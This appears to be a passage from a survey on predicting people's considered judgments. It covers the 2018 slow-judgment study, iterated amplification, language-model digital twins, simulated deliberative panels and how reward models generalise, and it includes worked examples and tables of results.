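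Predicting slow judgments takes more than knowing the correct answers. A model that predicted that everyone would answer correctly with full confidence had an error of 0.216 on estimation questions, far worse than always answering 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong. A model that used only whether each statement was true, and predicted people's average answer to statements of that kind, had an error of 0.111. The regression had a lower error than this with all the slow labels, so it must have captured something about how people respond to particular questions.

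A method that ignores who is answering makes the same prediction for everyone. If half the people end up at 90% on a question and half at 30%, the best single prediction is 60%, with a squared error of 0.09. Such a method could help a town estimate its voters' average considered view, but it would be of little use for predicting any one voter's view.

### Why the predictions were poor

Evans and colleagues mostly blame their data. The fast and slow answers were too similar, partly because people who were confident early were less likely to change their minds. When the two are nearly the same, a method can do well by copying the fast answer without learning anything about how reflection changes it.

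Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. The researchers ranked participants by accuracy on a random half of the data and checked the ranking against the other half. They could not rule out that the top two-thirds were equally accurate. The median participant had answered only five questions of each type, which is very little data for learning a person's habits.

The algorithms also couldn't use what the questions said. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, and the language models the researchers tried tended to overfit, learning quirks of the training questions that didn't carry over to others. The methods that worked could therefore predict slow answers only to questions that other people had already answered.

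### What a better data set needs

A long time limit does not guarantee a considered judgment, so the slow answers should come from tasks where extra work keeps improving the answer, and people have to do that work. In Evans's earlier pilot, the quickest answers to estimation questions were right 59% of the time and the slowest 79%. On political claims the figures were 56% and 65%, and the squared error tended to rise with time because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

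People also often miss time limits. In an experiment reported in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, people were asked for a first answer within 5 seconds and managed this only about a quarter of the time. When they reconsidered, they took a median of 14 seconds, or 41 if they had to justify the answer, so asking for reasons seems to be an easy way to get people to think more. *Adieu Bias* describes a stricter design, in which people answer within 3 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. This suits psychologists who want a first answer free of deliberation, but it is probably a mistake for prediction, because the quick answers need to be easy to collect and informative, and the dots are meant to make thinking harder.

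Someone who has already given a quick answer may stick with it to be consistent, which would make quick and slow answers look more alike than they should. Researchers could check this by asking a randomly chosen group for slow answers only.

They also need many more answers from each person. Suppose Alice's considered answers are typically 10 points higher than other people's, and each answer varies by about 30 points for unrelated reasons. After five questions, the uncertainty in her average is $30/\sqrt5$, or about 13 points, which is too large to detect the difference. After 100 questions, the uncertainty is 3 points.

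Factual questions are convenient because researchers can check the answers, but they are a poor substitute for questions about preferences. Evans and colleagues tried asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. The experiment in *Reasoning about climate change* has a design that would suit studying preferences, in which people rate their agreement with an argument on a scale from 0 to 100, first immediately and then after as much reflection as they like. Adding several intermediate times would let researchers test whether early changes predict later ones. Today's language models could also make much better use of the arguments' wording than the models of 2018.

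Anyone collecting such data also has to decide how to split the budget between quick and slower answers. In the pilot, models predicted the most thorough judgments better with about two quick answers for each slower one than with about ten, at the same total cost. The best ratio presumably depends on how often quick answers mislead.

### When most quick answers are wrong in the same way

Suppose the company with the data box asks 1,000 customers whether it may sell "anonymous" records, and 80% quickly say yes, but only 30% would still say yes after spending an hour learning how buyers can match such records to names. Asking another 10,000 customers for quick answers would only measure the 80% more precisely.

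A few slow answers to the same question can help a lot. The average of $n$ of them has an expected squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7/n = 0.21/n$, while the quick average has a squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so even one slow answer is slightly better than all the quick ones. If reflection changed the average by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%, it would take more than 21 slow answers to beat the quick average.

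A hierarchical model may still give these slow answers too little weight, because it also relies on what happened with other questions. In a simplified version, the typical change from quick to slow is zero, and changes vary between questions with a standard deviation of $s$. The model moves from the quick average towards the slow one by a fraction

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 0.21/n}.$$

Suppose that the changes on earlier questions were small ($s$ = 10 points) and that the slow answers to the new question average about 30%. The model predicts 70% with 5 slow answers, 55% with 21, and 40% with 84. If the earlier questions had included some large reversals, so that $s$ was 40 points, 5 slow answers would have brought the prediction down to about 40%. Slow answers to a varied set of questions are therefore worth collecting, because they show how far quick answers can be from considered ones.

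This question has no slow answers, so a model has to learn from the other questions how answers change on reflection. Suppose half of those questions also use a reassuring word like "anonymous", and their averages fall by 50 points on reflection, while the other averages don't change. A model that doesn't use the wording will subtract 25 points from every quick average. It will predict 55% here, which is 25 points too high, and its predictions for the plainly worded questions will be 25 points too low. A model that can recognise the reassuring words could get both kinds right.

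Choosing some questions at random for slow answers gives questions like this one a chance of being included. If the company tried to save money by collecting slow answers only where the quick ones were divided, it would skip this question, because 80% agreement makes it look settled.

### Using each predictor to train the next

Someone who has a fast predictor of her slow judgments can use it as an assistant and reach better judgments than she could alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose repeating this many times. In the amplification step, a person $H$ splits a question into parts, copies of the predictor $X$ answer the parts, and she combines their answers. In the distillation step, $X$ learns to give the combined answer directly. Each round is then

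$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, X_n)\big).$$

Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person asks copies of $X$ about costs, likely use and risks, then decides how much each should count. Those weights are value judgments, and $X$ is meant to learn them along with the facts. At the start $X$ is useless and the person works alone. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* notes that distillation therefore begins as much the same problem as the 2018 experiment. (Ought is the non-profit that worked on the experiment with Oxford researchers.) *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the method to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by searching slowly through possible moves and training a network to guess what the search would choose.

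Christiano and colleagues offer this as an alternative to inferring preferences from behaviour, since in every round someone carries out a slow process whose answers $X$ can learn from. But the process becomes the definition of good reflection. If the person never thinks to ask who buys the records, and nothing in the sub-answers prompts her to, more rounds won't correct the omission.

The essay *implementing our considered judgment* describes an extreme version of this idea. A predictor answers 99% of questions immediately. For the other 1%, a person thinks for a few days, consulting the predictor as often as she likes, and her answer becomes training data. Her judgment counts as considered when this process would no longer change it. Such a judgment is stable but not necessarily right. According to the essay, a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be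 no better than her first reaction.

It also points out that if the training questions were chosen at random from all possible strings of text, nearly all of them would be gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and wrong on every question anyone cares about. It proposes training the predictor instead on the kinds of questions people actually ask it while working out their answers.

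#### How errors build up

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The method learned almost as fast as training on correct answers, and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a problem. They say these tests don't show whether people can split up real questions. Even on the artificial problems, $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified process it imitated, and accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of difficulty.

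Small errors can compound when answers are built from other answers. If an answer needs three independent sub-answers, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils it, the answer is right 86% of the time. If answers of that quality become the sub-answers at the next level, accuracy falls to 63%, and a further level lowers it to 25%. Asking three copies and taking the majority would cut an independent 5% error rate to 0.7%, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that every copy makes, such as taking the word "anonymous" at face value.

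A more realistic test shows the same difficulty. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise passages of novels, then summarise those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People rated the whole-book summaries well below those from any of the separate steps. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for their hand in a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. People who judged the higher-level summaries compared them only with the summaries below, so they could not notice such a mistake. Each round of training also changed the summaries that the higher levels received, so those levels worked from material unlike their training data.

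Bias doesn't always grow from round to round, though. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models a slant, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on the previous one's output. The slant usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs using free-form documents, it grew in 12. It grew reliably only when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, and mostly stopped growing when they restarted from the original model each time. This is a good reason to restart at each distillation step. But these experiments had no slower process between generations, so they can't show whether amplification would enlarge a mistake.

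Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that might defeat his approach, including errors that amplification enlarges. Collecting some slow judgments from unaided people in every round would catch part of the drift, but only on questions that someone can still answer alone.

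## Predicting considered views with language models

The methods in the 2018 study could predict someone's considered answer to a question only if other people had already answered it. A pretrained language model, trained to predict text from a very wide range of writing, can make predictions about a question that nobody has answered. It has also learned a lot about which opinions tend to go together, so it needs much less data about any one person. But most of that writing records what people say in everyday life, and researchers have tested the models far more on such answers than on what people conclude after reflection.

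### Getting a model to predict one person

The simplest method needs no training. The researcher puts an interview with the person, or a list of her past answers, into the prompt and asks the model how she would answer a new question. Researchers often call the result a digital twin.

Few-shot preference optimisation, which Singh and colleagues proposed in *FSPO* (2025), trains a model to learn a new person's preferences from a handful of comparisons. During training, for each of many users, the model sees a few of the user's past comparisons and has to predict another of her choices. Singh and colleagues trained mostly on invented users, and real people then preferred the personalised answers about 70% of the time.

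A third method assumes that a few qualities explain most choices of a given kind, and that people differ in how much weight they give each. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model find these qualities. For films, it listed reasons for choosing one over another and condensed them into ten qualities, such as emotional depth and humour. It then scored the films by comparing them on each quality. For each new person, the method only has to learn ten weights, whereas the underlying model describes each film with 4,096 numbers.

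A smaller example with two dimensions shows what a few choices can settle. Suppose the company with the data box offers plans that differ in privacy, measured in steps, and in the yearly discount, measured in units of \$10. A customer's reward for a plan is

$$r = w_p \times \text{privacy} + w_d \times \text{discount}.$$

The company asks her whether she would give up one step of privacy for money. She refuses \$10 and \$20 but accepts \$30. If she never makes mistakes, a step of privacy is worth between \$20 and \$30 to her. If her choices are noisy, as the logistic formula assumes, many other weights remain possible.

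| $w_p$ and $w_d$ | Value of a step of privacy | Probability of her three choices | Chance that she would accept \$40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | \$25 | 51% | 95% |
| 4 and 1 | \$40 | 23% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.4 | \$25 | 20% | 65% |
| 50 and 20 | \$25 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Her choices favour the first row over the second by only about 2.3 to 1, although the two rows give very different predictions about an offer of \$40. The choices also can't show how decisive she is, because larger weights in the same proportion always fit the choices better. A fitting program therefore needs a penalty to stop the weights from growing without limit.

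Other people's weights can fill this gap. If nine customers in ten resemble the first row and the tenth resembles the second, the odds in favour of the first row rise to about 20 to 1. This lets the method work with so little data, but most of the confidence comes from other customers. If she is the one in ten, the company will be confidently wrong about her. If all three offers involved advertisers, her choices are no evidence of how much more she would mind an insurer, so her weight on that dimension would come entirely from other people.

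Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse this dependence on prior expectations more generally. They use a standard guarantee that accuracy on new questions will probably be no worse than accuracy on the known answers minus a penalty. Leaving out small constants, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{b/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of known answers and $b$ measures in bits how unexpected the whole pattern of answers is, with each bit halving its prior probability. If the model gave someone's pattern of answers a prior probability of 1 in 16, then $b$ is 4, and 100 answers bring the penalty down to 20 percentage points. For a pattern with a prior probability of one in a million, $b$ is about 20, and the same guarantee takes 500 answers.

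Qiu and colleagues prove that the starting point with the best worst-case guarantee of this kind is the model closest to the source of the data. For ordinary survey answers, that is plausibly a model trained on ordinary writing. Such a model may be a worse starting point for considered views, especially where reflection leads people to conclusions that few of them have written down.

### What people say now

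For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting agents matched people's answers to a long social survey 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would match 68%. Agents given only demographic details scored about 71% on the same measure, so the interviews improved the predictions.

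A later test had weaker results. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins built from these answers with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between twin and person averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did.

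The two results are compatible, because a model can match many answers without learning much about individuals. If 80% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time but doesn't help identify who would say no.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on about 900 people. Half judged moral dilemmas, and the other half said which of two films they would rather watch right now. After 20 choices each, the ten discovered dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. Allowing corrections improved accuracy by another 2 to 5 points for the dilemmas. For films, it improved accuracy by 2.6 points when people re-rated the inferences on a five-level scale, but did not improve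 it when they could only keep or delete them.

Even so, the people who could only keep or delete inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the edited profile to the unedited one. People may therefore prefer a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to validate a digital twin by asking the person it models whether it sounds right.

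#### Groups instead of people

Models do much worse when they have only a demographic sketch. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions from national surveys as 640 invented Korean personas, each with a short biography. Within demographic groups, the share choosing each option differed from the survey results by 29 percentage points on average. For example, 98% of the personas wanted looser income limits for housing loans, compared with 53% of real respondents.

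The agents also varied too little. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of top options on the original questionnaires 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people from the same group.

The agents were also unreliable in predicting the direction of differences between demographic groups, getting it right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51. For example, when asked whether to protect the environment with stronger penalties or voluntary efforts, only 32% of agents simulating people aged 60 and over favoured penalties, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people of that age, 53% did, slightly more than among people in their twenties. Adding the biography to the demographic details did not change the average error.

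Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, attribute such failures to models that imitate how members of a group are supposed to sound, without representing why any of them holds a view. They cite a study in which GPT-4, prompted to speak as a Black woman, produced openings such as "Hey girl!" They accept that any simulation has to generalise about groups, but object to generalising from one label at a time when age, class and experience affect people's views in combination. They propose recording people's reasons and reusing them. If someone has explained what she thinks about crowded streets and about buses, a model could combine the two to predict her view of new housing near a station. This is sensible, though it relies on her giving the real reasons for her opinions.

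### What people say after hearing arguments

A model that perfectly reproduced what the customer says today would repeat her mistake about "anonymous" records. To predict her considered view, it also has to predict how she would change her mind.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a first small step toward predicting considered views. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and first answer, and the same comments.

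Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction. Their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points, and the sixth model's by 0.90. Part of this error may be unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer twice, even when they haven't changed their minds.

The models got the pattern of changes wrong, which averages can hide. People usually kept their first answer, but those who changed it often moved a long way, while the models produced many small shifts. Suppose seven people in ten keep their answer and three move by two points. A model that moves six of the ten by one point matches the average size of the change, but it predicts twice as many changes, each half as large.

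The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were also had almost no correlation with the rankings of the people they were simulating. People disagreed with each other about this much more than their simulated versions did. Some models also responded to framing where people did not. One model lowered its agents' support for a basic income by 0.54 of a point when the topic was phrased as a statement in favour of it, but by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. People's support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively, a difference that was not significant. A simulation meant to remove the effects of framing could therefore add new ones.

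The models' accuracy depended on having the person's real first answer. When they had to guess it from the person's demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution of first answers wrong, predicting too few strong opinions, and their predictions of the second answers were then significantly biased too. But removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up in longer simulations, because the second round starts from opinions the model produced in the first. A project that simulates a month of reflection would need to check the simulated opinions against real ones along the way.

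### Leike's simulated panels

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested training language models on real deliberation. He was concerned with questions that a company has to settle for all its users, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a certain joke. Panels of randomly chosen citizens could decide only a few of these, because there are millions of questions and he estimated that a reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A language model of the time could simulate dozens of hours of discussion for a dollar.

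His proposal has four steps.

1. Collect questions that turn on values, starting with difficult cases that chatbots already face.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to research the facts, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape her views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given what she wrote about herself.
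4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions.

Leike imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that users could press to object. This would start a discussion among a simulated panel, which anyone could read. If the panel disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers. He did not want simulated panels to replace real ones on important decisions.

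He saw the plan as a concrete but cautious step towards coherent extrapolated volition. The simulated people would not develop new moral views of their own. When real people changed their values, the company would record new panels and retrain the model, which limits moral progress to human speed. This is much safer than trusting a long extrapolation that nobody can check. Even so, the model has to predict how people would deliberate on questions they have never discussed, and each step can go wrong.

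#### Choosing questions and recording people

Leike would have workers pick out conversations that might be controversial. They would miss questions that only look settled, like the sale of "anonymous" records, unless they also picked some conversations at random.

The AI assistants in the second step might also influence what people conclude. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) provide some evidence on this in *DeliberationBench*. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six language models, three quarters of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. The 65 policy proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so Hewitt and colleagues could compare the changes in opinion with those among people who had deliberated together.

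After about ten minutes of conversation, average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. Conversations about travel had no such effect. This is fairly reassuring, since shifts caused only by a model's biases would be unlikely to match the polls across so many proposals. But they might still match if the models and the poll organisers relied on the same respectable sources. Hewitt and colleagues note that similar changes can come from very different processes.

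Deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 of a point on an eleven-point scale, but the conversations did not narrow it. An AI assistant is probably a reasonable substitute for the briefing booklet, but less so for the other people in the room. Leike's plan includes both an assistant and other people, which seems right.

What participants write about themselves matters too. Leike would rather have a page about someone's life experience than demographic labels, because people with the same labels often disagree. The Korean biographies show that length alone is not enough, although a language model invented them. The two-hour interviews with real people did help. The results of Pohl and colleagues suggest that the most useful thing a participant can write down is her view on the question before the discussion starts, but that view won't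 be available for a new question.

#### Training the model and checking it

Leike considers three ways to measure whether the training has worked. The usual measure is how well the model predicts the next word of the transcripts, but a model can score well on this mostly by copying people's phrasing. Participants could instead rate how well the model represents them, but the film experiment shows that people can approve of a profile that predicts no better. The third measure, which compares the decisions of simulated panels with those of real ones, is the most expensive, but Leike rightly considers it the closest to what matters.

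Some evidence suggests that training helps. *DEBATE* (2025) compares groups of simulated people with the human groups they are modelled on. Without training, the simulated groups converged on one opinion much more than the human groups did. Training three small models on recorded discussions reduced this convergence, even for groups and topics absent from the training data. The models improved less at matching how people's opinions changed, and differences remained.

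#### Running the panel

Jang and colleagues compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. In a control condition, each agent wrote the same number of contributions but never saw anyone else's.

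| Share in favour of resuming | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Range of all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. A forecast that the first survey's result would not change would have been about 2 points off, whereas the closest simulated discussion was 10 points off.

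When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly stated what the real panel had recommended, so they did not lack the relevant facts. Giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any model more than 2 points closer.

This is strong evidence against running such panels on models with thin profiles and no training on deliberations, but it doesn't test Leike's whole proposal. The agents had five facts about each person instead of a page or two. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and three rounds of short contributions are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. A fair test would be to train a model on several real panels and have it predict the outcome of one it hadn't seen.

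### Whose reflection is it?

The agents who wrote alone ended up close to those who joined a discussion, so most of the change in their views did not come from hearing other people's arguments. Jang and colleagues found the same in discussions of the survey questions. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, but on six of seven questions the groups ended up with similar views whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each.

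The agents' agreement is more likely to come from a default opinion in the model than from good reasoning. The groups tended to finish on the side that most of the agents had picked before any discussion, so a starting view assigned to an agent probably holds back the default only for a while. People who weigh the same evidence carefully should sometimes reach the same conclusion from different starting points, but these questions were about priorities, such as whether to spend limited money on flood defences or on renewable energy, where better reasoning need not produce agreement.

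A reader of the transcripts would probably not notice this, because the agents gave reasons, responded to each other and were polite. On most measures of discussion quality, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which many did. So if a model predicts that the customer would come to accept data sharing after a month of thought, a plausible transcript of that month is weak evidence that she would.

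Making the agents hold on to their starting views is a poor solution. When each agent restated its position in one line, far fewer changed sides. In the reactor experiment, telling agents how their real counterparts had answered the first survey brought the final result closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents then stuck to the side they had been given. In another test, each agent read an argument against its own position. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own earlier statement. They switched less often when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. The agents' apparent firmness or open-mindedness can therefore depend on who an argument is attributed to.

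#### Combining the simulated views

The fourth step also needs a rule for turning the panel's views into a decision. Leike discusses having the panel talk until it reaches a compromise, ordinary voting, and quadratic voting, in which casting $n$ votes on a question costs $n^2$ credits. Suppose five members mildly favour an answer and spend 1 credit each on one vote. Two members who strongly object can spend 9 credits each on three votes, defeating it six to five. Real voters might trade votes, but a simulation can prevent this.

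But the rule works only if the model accurately predicts how strongly people feel. The models that Pohl and colleagues tested produced too many neutral answers and, in most cases, too few extreme ones. If a model gives the two objectors mild views as well, they lose 5 to 2. Leike suggests rerunning a panel with different members and voting rules to see whether the decision changes, but this can't reveal a strong objection that the model never produces.

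He also lists drawbacks that better prediction would not remove. Most people would never take part, and no person would have made the decisions that turned out badly. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) considers such uses of language models, including predicting voters' preferences over choices they have not seen, and finds that the results so far are mixed.

### People who cannot decide

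So far the models have had to predict an answer even if the person would not have one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons someone may be unable to choose. If a runaway trolley will destroy either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, she has no reason to care which. If it will kill either her mother or a thousand strangers, she has very strong reasons on both sides and may have no way to weigh them. A survey that makes her pick one records the same kind of answer in both cases.

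The difference matters for the customer who refused \$20 and accepted \$30. Suppose the company now offers \$25. If she is forced to choose, her answer cuts the range in half. If she says she doesn't mind either way, the company learns that a step of privacy is worth about \$25 to her. But if she is torn between her privacy and her family's budget, she might be just as unable to answer at \$35 or \$50. If the company forced her to choose each time, her answers could be close to random over that whole range, and the fitted weights would make it look as if she hardly cares about her privacy or the budget.

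In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even if the reports don't distinguish conflict from indifference. When undecided people had to answer, the loss in accuracy depended on how they chose, for example at random or by falling back on one favourite principle. The loss was large by some measures and modest by others. The simulated respondents reported their indecision as the model assumed, but real people might say "I can't decide" just to finish sooner.

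People cannot express some views through separate comparisons. Suppose a member of one of Leike's panels thinks that a chatbot may joke about any religion as long as it treats them all alike. Whether she accepts a joke about one religion depends on how the chatbot handles jokes about the others. If the panel considers one joke at a time, her answers will look inconsistent, and a model trained on them may learn a preference about particular religions that she doesn't have. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most extreme views of this kind, however many cases people judge. They recommend asking people to state such principles directly and using those principles to interpret their other answers.

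Panels recorded to train a model should let participants finish undecided and say why. Otherwise, the model will learn that everyone reaches a conclusion by the end of the session.

### Predicting experts' judgments of research

Forming a considered opinion of a research proposal also takes time, and few people are qualified to do it. Automating AI safety research would require models to judge ideas that are hard to check, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

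The researchers who supplied the labels first scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. A model guessing at random on this many pairs would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, so the 60% result is only weak evidence of any skill.

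It is less clear how considered the experts' preferences were. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The discussion stage makes the labels better than first impressions, but a researcher who spent a month on a proposal might still change her mind. Keeping only confident labels makes the answers more reliable but removes the proposals that left the experts unsure. A high score therefore would not show that a model can tell when experts would remain undecided.

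## Extending learned preferences to situations nobody has judged

The experts who labelled the *TASTE* proposals had read them, but a reward model in use has to score answers nobody has read. An AI system acting for someone may also have to choose between outcomes nobody has faced. In both situations, the prediction depends on what the new case has in common with cases people have judged.

### From texts to features

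To predict unseen comparisons from recorded ones, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the records show what people would choose from each pair, that no hidden cause affects both what people see and what they like, and that there is overlap. But overlap is hopeless for raw text. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $10^{60}$ possible answers of 20 words, so a billion ratings would cover almost none of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited list of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Some features belong to the prompt, such as its topic. Others depend on the prompt and the answer together, such as whether the answer is correct. If $g$ turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of features $z$, then

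$$R(x,y) = R(z), \qquad z = g(x,y).$$

Overlap now has to hold only for combinations of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. Ratings of old answers can predict the rating of a new answer with the same combination of features.

This works only if the features are the right ones. If they include accuracy and length but not reassuring words like "anonymous", the model will treat two answers as equivalent when customers would react to them quite differently. Leaving out features of the prompt can be just as bad. People want a summary to be more concise than a story, so a model that ignores the task may learn a compromise that suits neither. In practice, a neural network learns the features from the ratings instead of using a handwritten list, and it may learn ones that merely happened to accompany good answers.

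### Accuracy and length

Suppose the company with the data box has a chatbot that answers questions about its terms, and customers rate the answers. Accuracy is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The reward is

$$r = a \times \text{accuracy} + b \times \text{length}.$$

In the data, every accurate answer is long and every inaccurate one is short. Customers choose the long, accurate answer 88% of the time, so the logistic formula gives $a + b = 2$. Many pairs of weights $a$ and $b$ fit the data equally well.

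| Answer | Reward | If $a=2$, $b=0$ | If $a=1$, $b=1$ | If $a=0$, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | $a+b$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short and accurate | $a$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long and inaccurate | $b$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Short and inaccurate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if neither weight can be negative, a short accurate answer may be worth anything from 0 to 2, and so may a long inaccurate one. The chance that a customer would choose the short accurate answer over the long inaccurate one could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 88%. More ratings of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. A fitting program that penalises large weights would choose $a = b = 1$ and predict 50%, as it would if customers did care equally about accuracy and length.

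A different kind of comparison determines $a$ and $b$. If customers choose a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one 73% of the time, then $a - b = 1$, so $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0.5.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlations also harm reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and trained reward models on sets of 15,000 answer pairs, varying the correlation between the two scores from set to set. They then tested the models on new pairs like those in training, and on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

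| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder regardless of the correlation, because the two answers' advantages partly cancel out, and this probably explains much of the gap in the first column. But the gap doubles when the correlation rises. Accuracy on similar pairs falls by less than 2 points, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the value in the third column.

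Even at a correlation of 0.9, the models had some conflicting pairs to learn from. If the score differences follow a bell curve, about 14% of pairs conflict, compared with half when there is no correlation. More data of the same kind would therefore eventually help, unlike in the example of the company's chatbot.

### Users who write their own prompts

The condition about hidden causes often fails because users both write the prompts and rate the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with HH-RLHF, a public data set in two parts. In the first, people asked for help and judged how helpful the answers were. In the second, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged how harmless the answers were. The original data contain no judgments of how helpful the answers in the second part were, though a developer might well want to predict them.

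Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels for these missing judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 examples that varied in how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim. They compared a plain model with one that has a separate output for each aim. A third model also had an adversary, a second network trained to predict the rater's aim from the learned features. Training adjusts the features to make that prediction harder. The table shows accuracy on mismatched examples, such as provocative prompts with answers rated for helpfulness.

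| Training examples where prompt and aim match | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 60.0% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Separate outputs | 62.9% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| Separate outputs and adversary | 63.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

When prompt and aim always matched in training, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched examples, although the third was right 68.4% of the time on matched ones. The adversary helped only when the training data contained some mismatched examples. In the set with 90% matches, having 3,000 mismatched examples improved the third model's accuracy by more than 5 points. This is a good reason to spend money on assigning some prompts to raters at random before trying more sophisticated models.

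The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers told each model what the rater was aiming for. A company usually doesn't know this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from their background and earlier conversations. Either method would help only to the extent that the explanation or guess is right.

### How reward models handle unfamiliar inputs

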